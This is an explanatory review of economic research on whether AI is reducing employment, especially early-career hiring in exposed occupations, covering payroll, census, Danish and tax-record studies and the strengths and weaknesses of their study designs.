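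The fall in young employment looks real in office industries, where AI use is also high, but the evidence for it elsewhere is weak. The regional pattern is consistent with this. In ADP's records, young employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, compared with 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. It also fell more, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. These states may also have large technology industries, so AI use may not be the only difference.

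Government employment records are not limited to ADP clients. Lee Tucker's *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which cover most American jobs, and ranks combinations of industry and state by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12%, after statistical adjustment, in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. The pattern appears in most sectors and resulted mainly from fewer hires.

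The rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, mostly because the workforce had shrunk. For example, if an industry with 100 young workers cuts its hiring of young people from 10 a quarter to 8, its hiring rate falls from 10% to 8%. When its young workforce eventually shrinks to 80, the rate returns to 10%, although the industry still hires two fewer young people a quarter than before.

Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025. That is more than the ADP study's adjustment suggests, but it leaves most of the decline unexplained. Some tests also show shifts in hiring and employment around the start of the pandemic, so the evidence for parallel trends is again imperfect.

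Hiring in Tucker's data fell as soon as ChatGPT appeared. The timing suggests a link with AI, but very few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Either some employers stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work later, or something else reduced hiring at about the same time.

### Employers that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used job advertisements and the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms to look for employers that use AI. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build generative AI into the firm's work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

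Junior employment at AI adopters and other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023 it fell at adopters relative to other firms, by about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment grew faster at adopters throughout the period. Hosseini and Lichtinger found much the same result when they compared junior with senior staff inside each firm. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affected a whole firm equally, such as a loss of customers.

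The decline again came from hiring, which fell by much more than departures did. Junior employment fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI, and AI-exposed tasks became less common in job ads for junior staff at firms that adopted AI, but not in their ads for senior staff. These findings are some of the most direct evidence that firms are giving junior work to AI, because they show a change in the work itself as well as in the number of workers.

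Firms chose whether to adopt AI, and one that advertises for an AI specialist may also be planning a wider reorganisation with fewer junior posts. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment at adopters responds unusually strongly to interest rates. But Frank and colleagues point out that in the same data, junior employment across all firms stopped keeping pace with senior employment in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. Hosseini and Lichtinger also note that their measure misses firms whose staff use AI without a specialist, which probably makes the estimated effect too small.

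This result is negative, whereas entry-level headcount rose 12% at heavy AI spenders in the Ramp data, even though both studies use Revelio's seniority grades. Those heavy spenders are mostly small companies. The firms that advertise for AI specialists are about five times as large as other firms in their sample, and a large company has more junior posts to leave unfilled.

### Why unemployment need not rise

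A fall in hiring can remove many jobs from an occupation without adding much to unemployment. Suppose employers used to hire 800 of each year's graduates as programmers and now hire 650. Of the 150 who miss out, 100 find other work, 30 stay in education, 10 stop looking and 10 keep looking. Programming has lost 150 jobs, but only the 10 still looking for work count as unemployed.

Atkinson and Yamco found that young employment in exposed occupations has fallen mainly because fewer people moved straight into jobs from outside the workforce, as graduates do when they have a job waiting, rather than because of layoffs.

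Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, used the household survey's repeat interviews to measure the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs in exposed occupations. That rate was about 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, while the rate in occupations without exposure held steady at about 2% a month. There was no such fall for workers over 25. Unemployment among young workers from exposed occupations stayed flat.

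The 14% drop in entry is barely statistically significant, and the two rates visibly separate only in 2024. Some of the young workers who weren't hired may have stayed in jobs they already had. Still, if the drop lasted, it would eventually reduce the number of young workers in these occupations by about the same proportion, which is not far from the declines in ADP's and Tucker's records.

Layoffs seem to have risen for some older and better-educated workers. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, sorted new claims for unemployment benefit by the claimant's last occupation. Claims from exposed occupations did not surge statewide up to May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023 to 2025, up from 27.8% in 2017 to 2019, but Hyman and colleagues don't regard the increase as statistically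 significant.

Among people with bachelor's degrees, though, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area. The early peak suggests that the technology industry's post-pandemic layoffs caused much of the increase, since AI was far less capable in mid-2023 than in 2026. Hyman and colleagues find it harder to explain, without AI, why claims stayed high, but they don't say that AI was the cause.

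Unemployment claims show no unusual rise among young workers, but this isn't evidence that they are doing well, because many haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits and those who never got a first job can't claim. Hyman and colleagues checked that the data would detect AI layoffs by looking at six large employers that had announced them. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58% of those affected filed within ten weeks. No similar check is possible for jobs that employers never advertised.

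Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for harm among the people most likely to suffer from a hiring freeze. They used the household survey to follow people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, as new graduates start to look for work. If AI had closed off many first jobs by 2026, the group's unemployment should have been unusually high that summer.

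Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in summer 2026 compared with the four previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment rose more where remote work was common, which gives Lambert and Schindler's explanation a little support.

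This counts against a sudden collapse in graduate hiring in 2026. It is weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because hiring in exposed occupations had already begun to slow before the four earlier summers. If AI had been raising graduate unemployment a little each year since 2023, Fairlie and Wu's baseline would already include part of that increase.

The survey's size also limits the test. If it reaches 1,800 such graduates in a summer and 7% are unemployed, the margin of error for the difference between two summers is about 1.7 percentage points, so the survey would usually fail to detect a one-point rise. Every version of the measure misses graduates who settle for a different kind of job, because it counts them as employed.

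If many graduates were settling for less, more of them should be in jobs that don't require a degree. *Class of 2026*, by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, reports that a smaller share of young graduates held such jobs in 2026 than in 2017. EPI concludes that AI doesn't appear to be driving the weak market for graduates. However, the comparison with 2017 can't show how much has changed since 2022, and it doesn't count a graduate who becomes a teacher after failing to find work as a programmer, because teaching requires a degree.

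### Sweden and Britain

American employers faced steep interest-rate rises, a technology slump and a new tax treatment of software development within a year of ChatGPT's release, so evidence from other countries is useful. In Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues matched job advertisements to official employment records. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger's summary of the study, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by about 5.5% since ChatGPT's release, relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. Employment of workers over 50 rose slightly.

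The Swedish decline has the same age pattern as the decline in the ADP data but is much smaller. Comparing workers at the same employer removes the effect of shocks to whole firms. The 19% figure isn't adjusted for these shocks, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Sweden also raised interest rates in 2022, and remote work is common there, so those two objections apply to the Swedish study too.

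SIEPR reports that researchers have found a similar slowdown in hiring of young, exposed workers in Britain. Lambert and Schindler's data include Britain, and their doubts about separating the effects of AI from those of remote work apply there too. Danish researchers, who can link workers' own use of AI to their employment records, have found no effect on earnings or hours.

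## Delays between adopting AI and seeing its effect in the data

A study may find no effect on employment because AI has had none, or because the researchers looked too soon. Firms take time to reorganise work around AI, changes in hiring take time to affect employment, and statisticians take time to publish and correct their figures.

### From buying AI to reorganising work

A firm can buy AI tools in a day, but it may need years to change how its staff work. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that technologies used throughout the economy, such as computers and AI, require firms to redesign processes, retrain staff and develop new products. Firms spend wages and management time on this work, but official statistics count little of the result as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first and rises above it later, in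 the shape of a J.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm buys AI and has 10 workers spend a year redesigning the work, so output falls to 90. Measured output per worker falls by 10%, although the firm now owns a better process. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured output per worker rises by 33%, although it's only 20% above where it began. Employment hasn't changed, and the firm can only now tell whether it needs fewer people or can sell enough to need more.

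Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson use share prices to estimate companies' unmeasured investment in reorganisation. If investors value a company at more than its equipment is worth, the economists treat part of the difference as the value of that reorganisation. Their estimate of American productivity at the end of 2017 is 15.9% above the official level when they include such investment related to computer hardware and software. But share prices also reflect market power and investors' optimism, so some of the value attributed to reorganisation could come from those instead.

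The delay can be long. According to the paper's 2018 version, factories took a generation to benefit fully from electricity because they had to change their layouts. The paper also mentions a rival explanation for weak productivity growth, that the technology is less promising than people think. In the early years, the figures would look much the same under either explanation.

### The initial fall at American factories

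*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a J-curve in Census Bureau data on manufacturers. It covers AI that predates ChatGPT, such as software that inspects products or predicts when machines will fail. About 23% of plants used such AI in 2021.

Plants that used more AI were less productive. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, after adjusting for size, equipment, management practices and other digital technology. Among about 55,000 firms followed from 2012 to 2017, the same increase was associated with a fall in productivity of about 2%.

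A third estimate of the productivity loss is far larger, at 44%. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers didn't. Plants that didn't report the barrier used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and had about 6% lower output per worker. The method attributes the whole productivity difference to that small difference in AI use, so it multiplies the productivity difference by about 12. If those plants were also slightly less productive for other reasons, the method would multiply that error too. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 13% to 65%, and the estimate applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, about 3% of the sample. An April 2025 version of the paper put the loss at around 60 percentage points, probably because it treated a change in logs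 as a percentage.

The same method suggests that AI cut employment at these plants by about 43%, again with a very wide margin of error. But between 2017 and 2021, firms' employment grew by 0.8% more for each additional standard deviation of AI use in 2017, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. A study of the first years after adoption could therefore find job losses where a later one finds growth. However, the later figures cover only firms that survived, which makes the effect of AI look better.

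McElheran and colleagues don't know when each firm adopted AI, so they can't say how long the initial fall lasts. Their figures suggest recovery was slow. Labour productivity at the heavier users grew only 0.3% more over the four years to 2021, less than a fifth of the earlier 2% loss. The comparison is rough because the two estimates use different measures and adjustments, but the average adopter may well still have been behind in 2021.

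Losses were greatest at older plants, which gave up some useful management practices, such as making sure workers knew their production targets. A chatbot subscription may disrupt an office much less than new software disrupts an assembly line. In the Ramp data, for example, headcount at companies that spent heavily on AI grew gradually, with no initial fall.

### From changed hiring to changed employment

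Once a firm does change its hiring, its headcount responds slowly. Suppose a group of 100 customer service workers loses 30% of its members each year, and the employer replaces them all. Then AI leads the employer to cut annual hires from 30 to 24. After a year the group has 100 − 30 + 24 = 94 members. In the second year 30% of those 94 leave and 24 more people join, which leaves about 90. Employment approaches 80, the level at which a 30% departure rate produces 24 departures a year:

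employment after t years = 80 + 20 × 0.7^t

The departure rate determines how long this takes. The last column shows a group that loses only 10% a year, where the employer cuts hires from 10 to 8:

| Years after the cut | Employment if 30% leave each year | Employment if 10% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 94 | 98 |
| 2 | 90 | 96 |
| 5 | 83 | 92 |
| 10 | 81 | 87 |

A hiring manager sees the 20% cut in hiring at once, but a payroll study a year later finds that employment has fallen 6% in the first group and 2% in the second. Employment keeps falling for years even if the employer makes no further changes. A widening gap, like the one in ADP's records, is therefore weak evidence that AI's effect on hiring is growing.

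A cut in hiring may never show up in employment figures. If workers become nervous about the job market and only 24% leave each year instead of 30%, an employer with 100 workers can hire 24 people a year instead of 30 and stay the same size. Employment there doesn't change, but job seekers find a fifth fewer openings.

### From changed employment to published figures

The main sources on employment and AI use differ greatly in how soon their figures become available:

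| Source | Approximate delay | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payroll survey | 3 to 4 weeks | Repeated revisions |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Under a month | New AI question in November 2025 |
| Annual occupational survey | 2025 figures due in May 2026 | Pools three years of answers |
| Annual Business Survey | 2 years | Doesn't ask about AI every year |
| ADP payroll records | 2 months in the latest study | Covers only ADP's clients |
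| Online career profiles | Almost none | People may update them late |

The bureau revises each monthly payroll figure twice as late replies arrive. In November 2026, for example, it raised its estimate of jobs added in September from 29,000 to 60,000.

Once a year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its March employment estimate against unemployment-insurance records, which cover about 97% of payroll jobs. In February 2026, this benchmark revision lowered employment for March 2025 by 862,000, or 0.5%, according to the bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). That is nearly as many jobs as The Economist credits to AI. The revisions published that month also cut estimated job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Wichita Liberty's *January 2026 Jobs Report* (2026).

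A small revision to total employment can accompany a large one in an industry that uses a lot of AI. For March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) lowers the estimate of total employment by 79,000, or 0.1%, but raises the estimate for the information sector by 87,000, or 3%. If the error in the sector's estimate built up evenly over the preceding year, as the bureau normally assumes, about 36,000 of those 87,000 jobs already existed in August 2025 and the other 51,000 were added later. The sector's reported loss of 114,000 jobs in the year to August 2026 would then shrink to about 63,000. These figures are preliminary, and the final revision is due in February 2027.

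The annual occupational survey covers hundreds of detailed occupations but is slow to show a sudden change, because each set of estimates combines three years of data. If an occupation's share of an industry's jobs fell by 12% in the latest year only, a simple three-year average would show a fall of 4%. *OEWS Wages*, from California's employment department, discourages comparing these estimates over time.

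The Annual Business Survey has detailed questions about AI, but the answers describe older technology by the time they are published. Goldschlag notes that the 2023 survey, whose results the Census Bureau released in autumn 2024, covered AI use from 2020 to 2022. Nearly all of that period came before the release of ChatGPT.

Private data arrive sooner than official statistics but can be incomplete. Someone who starts a job in June may not add it to an online profile until autumn, and someone who loses a job may leave it listed for months. Fast official sources can have gaps too. The household survey has no data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown.

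### When hiring changes before adoption

AI can affect employment before a firm adopts it. An employer that expects software to take over some work next year may stop replacing workers who leave, to avoid hiring people it would soon lay off.

Suppose an insurer with 100 claims clerks decides in June 2025 to install AI the following January. It stops filling vacancies at once, and has 96 clerks in December and 94 by June 2026. A similar insurer with no such plan keeps 100 throughout. The plan and the software together have eliminated six jobs, but a study that uses December as its baseline finds a loss of only two.

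Checking for a trend that predates adoption can make the error worse. A researcher who sees that the insurer lost four clerks before adopting AI may conclude that it was already shrinking for other reasons. If that decline had continued, the insurer would have had 92 clerks in June 2026. It had 94, so AI would appear to the researcher to have saved two jobs.

Comparing this year's adopters with firms that will buy AI next year can also make AI's effect on hiring look better than it is, if the later adopters are already holding back on hiring in anticipation. This could account for some of the growth at heavy spenders in the Ramp data, though no one has measured how much.

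In Tucker's data, anticipation may also help explain why hiring of young workers fell so soon after ChatGPT's release. An earlier baseline would reduce the problem, but a baseline in 2021 or early 2022 falls within the pandemic hiring boom. Anticipation can also raise hiring, as when firms recruit engineers before they introduce a new system.

### Why older estimates may not describe current AI

By the time researchers can measure the effect of one kind of AI, firms may be using another. The records in Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study end in December 2024. Chatbots and coding assistants then mostly answered a request and left a person to decide what to do next. The agents that firms were adopting in late 2026 can carry out a series of steps on their own, such as writing a program, testing it and correcting the errors. An estimate of the effect of giving programmers faster suggestions may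 not apply when software completes the whole assignment.

Some calculations depend on the older way of working. Meng and Chen's benchmark, for example, assumes that each hour a worker spends using AI saves about 22 minutes. If an agent works alone for three hours after five minutes of instructions, the time a person spends using AI is no longer a good measure of how much work the AI replaces.

Even recent employment figures partly reflect older AI. In the example with 30% annual departures, about half of the eventual fall in employment appears within two years of the cut in hiring. Employment in mid-2026 therefore still reflects many decisions employers made in 2024. Surveys have a similar problem because respondents' understanding of "AI" changes as the technology does, as Goldschlag points out. A firm that reported using AI in both 2023 and 2026 may have replaced a writing assistant with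 a system that handles customer complaints.

Results from earlier AI tools, whether reassuring or alarming, are a limited guide to the effects of newer ones. Even if chatbots had no detectable effect in 2024, agents could still have a large one. The fall in hiring among early Copilot buyers doesn't mean that more capable AI would reduce hiring proportionally more, because it could also increase demand for workers.

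### Making "too early to see" testable

These delays are a good reason not to treat an early finding of no effect as final, but they can also be used to reject every such finding. Since electrification took a generation, someone who expects AI to transform employment could explain away twenty years of unchanged figures. The claim that it is too early to see an effect is testable only if the people making it state the minimum size of the effect they expect and the date by which it should appear.

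Amodei warned that AI could cause unemployment of 10% to 20% within five years, a period that ends in May 2030. McCrory forecast no noticeable rise within a year, by July 2027, but "noticeable" could mean a rise of 0.2 percentage points or of two.

The hiring example can be turned into a more precise test. Suppose someone predicts that from January 2027 agents will cut hiring by 20% in a group of occupations that 30% of workers leave each year. Compared with similar occupations, employment should then be about 3% lower on average in 2027 and 8% lower in 2028. With a year of data, the household survey's margin of error is about 4% for young workers in exposed occupations, and somewhat more for a comparison between groups, so the survey probably wouldn't detect the fall in 2027 but should detect the one in 2028. If the full 2028 data show no gap, either the prediction was wrong or something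 else, such as fewer departures, offset the cut, and hiring records could be used to tell which.

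## Study designs that can isolate AI's effect on employment

More years of data will narrow the margins of error, but a precise estimate can still be wrong about the cause. Whether a study isolates AI's effect depends on where its counterfactual comes from. The main designs differ as follows:

| Design | What it estimates | What must be true | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of occupations by exposure | Extra change in jobs where AI could do more of the work | No other shock hit those jobs harder, and the score ranks them correctly | Whether employers use AI; effects on all occupations alike |
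| Comparison of AI users with non-users | Extra change among workers or firms that use AI | Both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend | Effects on non-users, including hiring freezes in anticipation |
| Instrumental variable | Effect on firms that adopt because of an outside influence | That influence affects jobs only through AI | Firms whose decision didn't depend on it; effects on rivals |
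| Random access for individual workers | Effect on those workers' output | Colleagues' access doesn't affect the control group | The employer's decisions about headcount |
| Random rollout across firms | Effect on employment at the chosen firms | The other firms don't gain or lose from the rollout | Effects on rivals and suppliers |
| Random rollout across local markets | Total effect on jobs in a town or region | Few customers and workers cross the boundary | National effects |

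### Comparing occupations by exposure

Unlike studies of adoption, exposure studies can detect jobs lost before an employer starts using AI. If an employer stops hiring junior programmers because it expects AI to do their work next year, a study of adoption would treat it as a non-user and put it in the comparison group.

Exposed occupations are hard to compare with others because they differ in many ways. Besides pandemic overhiring and remote work, Brookings lists tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Those two could hide harm from AI. If tighter immigration rules reduce employment on farms and building sites, where AI can do little, office jobs will look healthy by comparison even if AI is eliminating some of them. Researchers therefore need to rule out other shocks before concluding that AI has had no effect, just as they do before concluding that it has had one. Equitable Growth's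 *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* makes this point about research by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found no evidence that large language models had affected American employment or wages.

AI exposure scores differ from one another and from data on who uses AI. Several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use, according to Brookings. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative survey to measure which tasks American workers use generative AI for, and found that exposure scores explain only part of the variation in use.

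Errors in an exposure score usually make AI's effect look smaller. Suppose all occupations are the same size, and AI cuts employment by 10% in half of them and has no effect on the rest. If the score puts a quarter of each half in the wrong group, employment falls by 7.5% in the group labeled exposed and by 2.5% in the other. The estimated gap is 5 percentage points, half the true gap.

Scores based on use have a different weakness, because the users of an AI product aren't a random sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026) found that reweighting to match official employment shares shrank estimates by 42% to 93%. They conclude that, because of this bias, the scores reflect how AI assists the product's users more than how it replaces workers. That makes sense, since people who have lost their jobs to AI no longer use it at work.

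Researchers can at least check whether a result holds when they use a different score. Eckhardt and Goldschlag took five measures from four papers and reached broadly the same conclusion with each. Their result is therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one score, but all five could still have the same flaw, such as treating every employer of accountants as equally affected.

### Danish workers and their employers

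Researchers can find out who uses AI and then look up what happened to them in government records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses this method in Denmark, where the statistics office can send a survey to anyone's official digital mailbox.

Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 workers to take a survey in late 2024 and received about 25,000 complete responses from people at 7,000 workplaces. The sample covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including software developers, teachers, journalists, accountants and office clerks. They asked workers whether they used chatbots at work and whether their employers encouraged it. They then matched the responses to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

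One study first compared chatbot users with people in the same occupation who didn't use chatbots and whose employers didn't encourage them to, adjusting for age, sex and experience. Users earned about 9% more if their employers encouraged chatbot use and 4% more if not. The records show that these premiums existed before ChatGPT, but researchers with only a 2024 survey might have attributed them to AI.

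After the release, users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of the comparison group. The confidence intervals rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. Users' earnings had been on a slightly better trend beforehand, which this estimate subtracts. Even people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day showed no detectable effect.

That comparison is weak evidence about lost jobs, because everyone in the sample was working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared the roughly 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with the rest, using employment records that include people who had since left. Total hours changed similarly at both kinds of workplace, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2%.

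The result for people early in their careers bears directly on the dispute over the American payroll data. Denmark has seen a similar decline, with early-career employment falling in software development, customer support, law and marketing. Across the exposed occupations, early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points from a base of about 8%. But the share didn't fall detectably faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. At most, encouragement could have lowered it by about a third of a point, so its largest possible contribution to the overall decline is:

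0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points

That is less than a quarter of the 0.6-point fall. But the study does not rule out a modest loss of early-career jobs at these workplaces, because its bound of a third of a point is about 4% of an 8% share.

Workers' accounts of their jobs may explain why employment didn't change. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots said they had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework that students had written with AI.

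One outcome did change, as chatbot users became more likely to have moved into a new occupation. By December 2024, the difference was about 4% of a full-time job per user. This shows that the method can detect a change, but not that chatbots helped people switch, because newcomers to an occupation may find chatbots more useful.

### How far the Danish result reaches

Denmark is probably not the main limitation. Its employers, much like American ones, can hire and fire at low cost, and its workers use generative AI about as much as Americans do. But the country has no equivalent of Silicon Valley, and other Danish evidence is less reassuring. Bonin and colleagues found that smaller Danish firms grew more slowly after adopting AI than they had before.

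The period matters more. The records end in December 2024, so they cover chatbots but not the AI agents that firms adopted later.

The two groups of workplaces also differed fairly little in AI use. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work, compared with 76% where the employer encouraged it but did nothing else. If AI's effect on hours is proportional to the share of staff who use it, this comparison captures only about 35% of the effect of going from no users to all users, so the 2% bound would allow a full effect of up to 2 / 0.35 = 5.7%. In workplaces that also bought a company chatbot and trained their staff, 93% of workers had used one, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no detectable change in employment there either.

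The Danish study also doesn't rule out the kind of hiring cut that Raymond and Dillon found among firms that bought GitHub Copilot. That cut was about 0.2% of the workforce a quarter, or 0.07% a month, and the Danish estimates rule out only changes in monthly job creation and destruction larger than 0.5% of employment. The two results can therefore both be right. They also come from different groups of workers, since Raymond and Dillon studied programmers at multinationals and the Danish study covers 11 occupations, including teachers.

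Effects on non-users are harder to assess because the study measures a gap between groups, which can't show a change that affects both groups equally (the "missing intercept" problem). Humlum and Vestergaard argue that chatbot users and their employers can affect everyone else only if their own pay or employment changes. Neither changed, so they infer that the effects on others were small. They also point out that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which is good evidence against a large general loss by the end of 2024.

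The weak point in this argument is that employers may act in anticipation of AI. If both groups of workplaces had cut graduate recruitment equally because they expected AI to improve, there would be no gap between them, even though young people had lost job opportunities. Humlum and Vestergaard name such anticipatory hiring freezes as a possible cause of the Danish decline, alongside general economic conditions. Their result shows that workplaces promoting chatbots didn't drive the decline, but it doesn't rule out that AI contributed in other ways.

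### American tax records

*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) links a Census Bureau survey of firms to the tax forms on which American employers report each worker's wages. It compares workers within each firm that adopted AI in 2021 or 2022. After adoption, wages of workers in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI grew 2 to 3 percentage points faster than those of their less exposed colleagues. The exposed workers were no more likely to have a drop in earnings that suggests a layoff.

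The average combines firms with different results. At adopting firms that were shrinking, exposed workers' wages fell behind by roughly 6% to 7%. AI may have caused both the shrinking and the wage gap, but a firm that is losing customers might also cut its analysts first.

Comparing colleagues rules out anything that affects a whole firm, such as a lost contract. But it also misses any effect AI has on everyone there, as well as people the firm would have hired without AI. These firms mostly adopted AI before ChatGPT, so the result is about older technology. Chequer and colleagues have also linked 2024 tax records to a survey that identifies firms using chatbots, but the Census Bureau has not yet released those results.

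### Instrumental variables

Linked records measure AI use much better than exposure scores do, but firms still choose whether to use it. An instrumental variable is something that changes a firm's likelihood of adopting AI and has no other effect on its employment. Researchers compare firms by this outside influence and then scale up the difference:

effect of adoption = difference in employment growth / difference in adoption rate

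Suppose an AI vendor opens offices in some cities, and 30% of firms there adopt AI, compared with 20% elsewhere. Employment grows by 4.5% in those cities and 4.0% in the others. Dividing the 0.5-point difference in growth by the 0.10 difference in adoption gives an estimated effect of 5 percentage points for firms that adopted AI because the vendor was nearby. But if the vendor chose cities that would have grown half a point faster anyway, the true effect is zero. Because the method divides by a small difference in adoption, even a small difference in growth from another cause can produce a large error.

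*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) uses companies' past hiring from particular universities to isolate AI's effect on employment. A company with long-standing ties to a university that later produced many AI specialists could recruit them more easily, so adopting AI cost it less. For example, BNY Mellon and State Street are similar financial companies, but BNY Mellon hired mainly from universities in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while State Street hired mainly from those in New England.

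For each university, the researchers multiply the share of a company's staff who came from there in 2005–09 by the share of the university's graduates who later worked in AI at other companies. They add up the results to get the company's predicted AI share. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2% of graduates from university X and 0.5% from university Y go into AI. A company that drew 60% of its staff from X and 40% from Y would have a predicted AI share of 1.4%, while one that drew 10% from X and 90% from Y would have 0.65%.

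To see what companies did with AI, Hampole and colleagues had a language model read the online résumés of AI specialists and extract more than a million descriptions of AI applications. They matched these by meaning to the tasks that make up each occupation. The study covers listed American companies from 2014 to 2023, and it finds effects in opposite directions:

- Demand fell for the tasks that AI could do. When a task's exposure at a company rose by one standard deviation, the company's job advertisements mentioned the related skills 2% less.
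- Occupations with more exposed tasks shrank within the company, by about 14.5% over five years for each standard deviation of average exposure.
- The loss was smaller where AI affected only a few of an occupation's tasks. Software that files expense reports lets an analyst spend more time on analysis, whereas a customer service chatbot can take over most of an agent's job. One standard deviation more concentration raised employment by about 7.5%.
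- Companies that used more AI grew faster, adding 6.8 percentage points to employment growth over five years for each standard deviation of AI use.

The best-paid occupations' share of employment rose by about 3% over five years. Exposure to AI alone would have cut it by about 7%, but these occupations were common at companies that used AI and grew. Food preparation and serving jobs lost 4.6% of their share even though AI could do little of the work, mainly because their employers rarely adopted it and grew more slowly.

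These are all changes in shares, so they must add up to zero. They show that growth at adopting companies offset most of the relative loss in exposed occupations, but not whether that growth added to total employment or displaced jobs at other companies.

### Whether university ties affect jobs only through AI

The main threat to the study is that a company with ties to Stanford or MIT may grow quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. It may have better managers, or be in a region where technology companies in general are growing. It may also have influenced what the university teaches.

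Hampole and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, which account for about half of AI employment in the data. They also removed the 50 companies that employed the most AI workers, along with the information, professional services and computer hardware industries. The estimates shrank slightly but remained statistically significant. In a separate test, they adjusted for each company's predicted supply of computing and engineering graduates in general. The results barely changed, which suggests that the estimates don't simply reflect access to technical talent.

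The tests make the assumption much more plausible, but they can't prove it. A less famous university that expanded its AI courses may have improved its economics and business teaching at the same time, and its traditional recruiters would have benefited from all three. Regional booms outside the best-known technology centres could also affect the results, since the researchers didn't estimate regional effects directly.

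The results describe companies that adopted more AI because they could recruit specialists to build it. A law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions doesn't need such specialists, so its experience could be different. The data also end in 2023, before most companies had used generative AI much.

The AI adopters that Hampole and colleagues studied were large, established companies, unlike the heavy spenders in the Ramp data, which were already growing unusually fast. Large, established companies tend to grow slowly, so simply comparing adopters with other companies understates AI's effect. The study's instrumental-variable estimates of AI's effect on firm growth are about 30% higher than those from simple comparisons.

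### European firms and their American counterparts

Aldasoro and colleagues used a different instrument and found a 4% gain in labour productivity at European adopters, with no adverse effect on employment. Their survey covers about 12,000 firms a year in the EU and 800 in the United States. They matched each European firm with American firms of the same sector and size that had similar innovation, investment, management practices and access to finance. They then used the share of those American firms that used AI to predict whether the European firm would.

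A European firm's own troubles can't influence how many American firms use AI, so predicting its AI use from American adoption removes some reverse causation. But predicted use is high for firms that resemble American adopters, which tend to be innovative and to invest heavily. Such firms may be more productive, and may keep more staff, with or without AI. The study's adjustments for country, sector, year and financial measures reduce this problem but don't remove it.

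The data also pool firms from 2019 to 2024 instead of following each one before and after adoption. The survey's definition of AI includes big data analytics, so the result is not a test of chatbots.

For generative AI, the scheduled contract reviews in Raymond and Dillon's study come closer to a good instrument. A review date that a company agreed to years earlier can lead it to buy Copilot sooner, and there is no obvious other way for the date to affect how many junior engineers the company hires.

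### Why productivity trials don't measure employment

A lottery is an ideal instrument because chance can't be related to a firm's plans. Researchers have run many randomised trials of AI, but most give some workers access to AI and measure how much they produce. The participants already have jobs, and these trials don't measure how many people firms decide to employ.

Suppose a call centre with 100 agents randomly gives half of them an AI assistant, and those 50 handle 15% more calls. The centre can now handle 7.5% more calls than it receives, so the manager leaves seven vacancies unfilled. If departures are equally common in both groups, each loses about 3.5 agents. The trial would show no difference in employment between the groups, even though AI had eliminated seven jobs.

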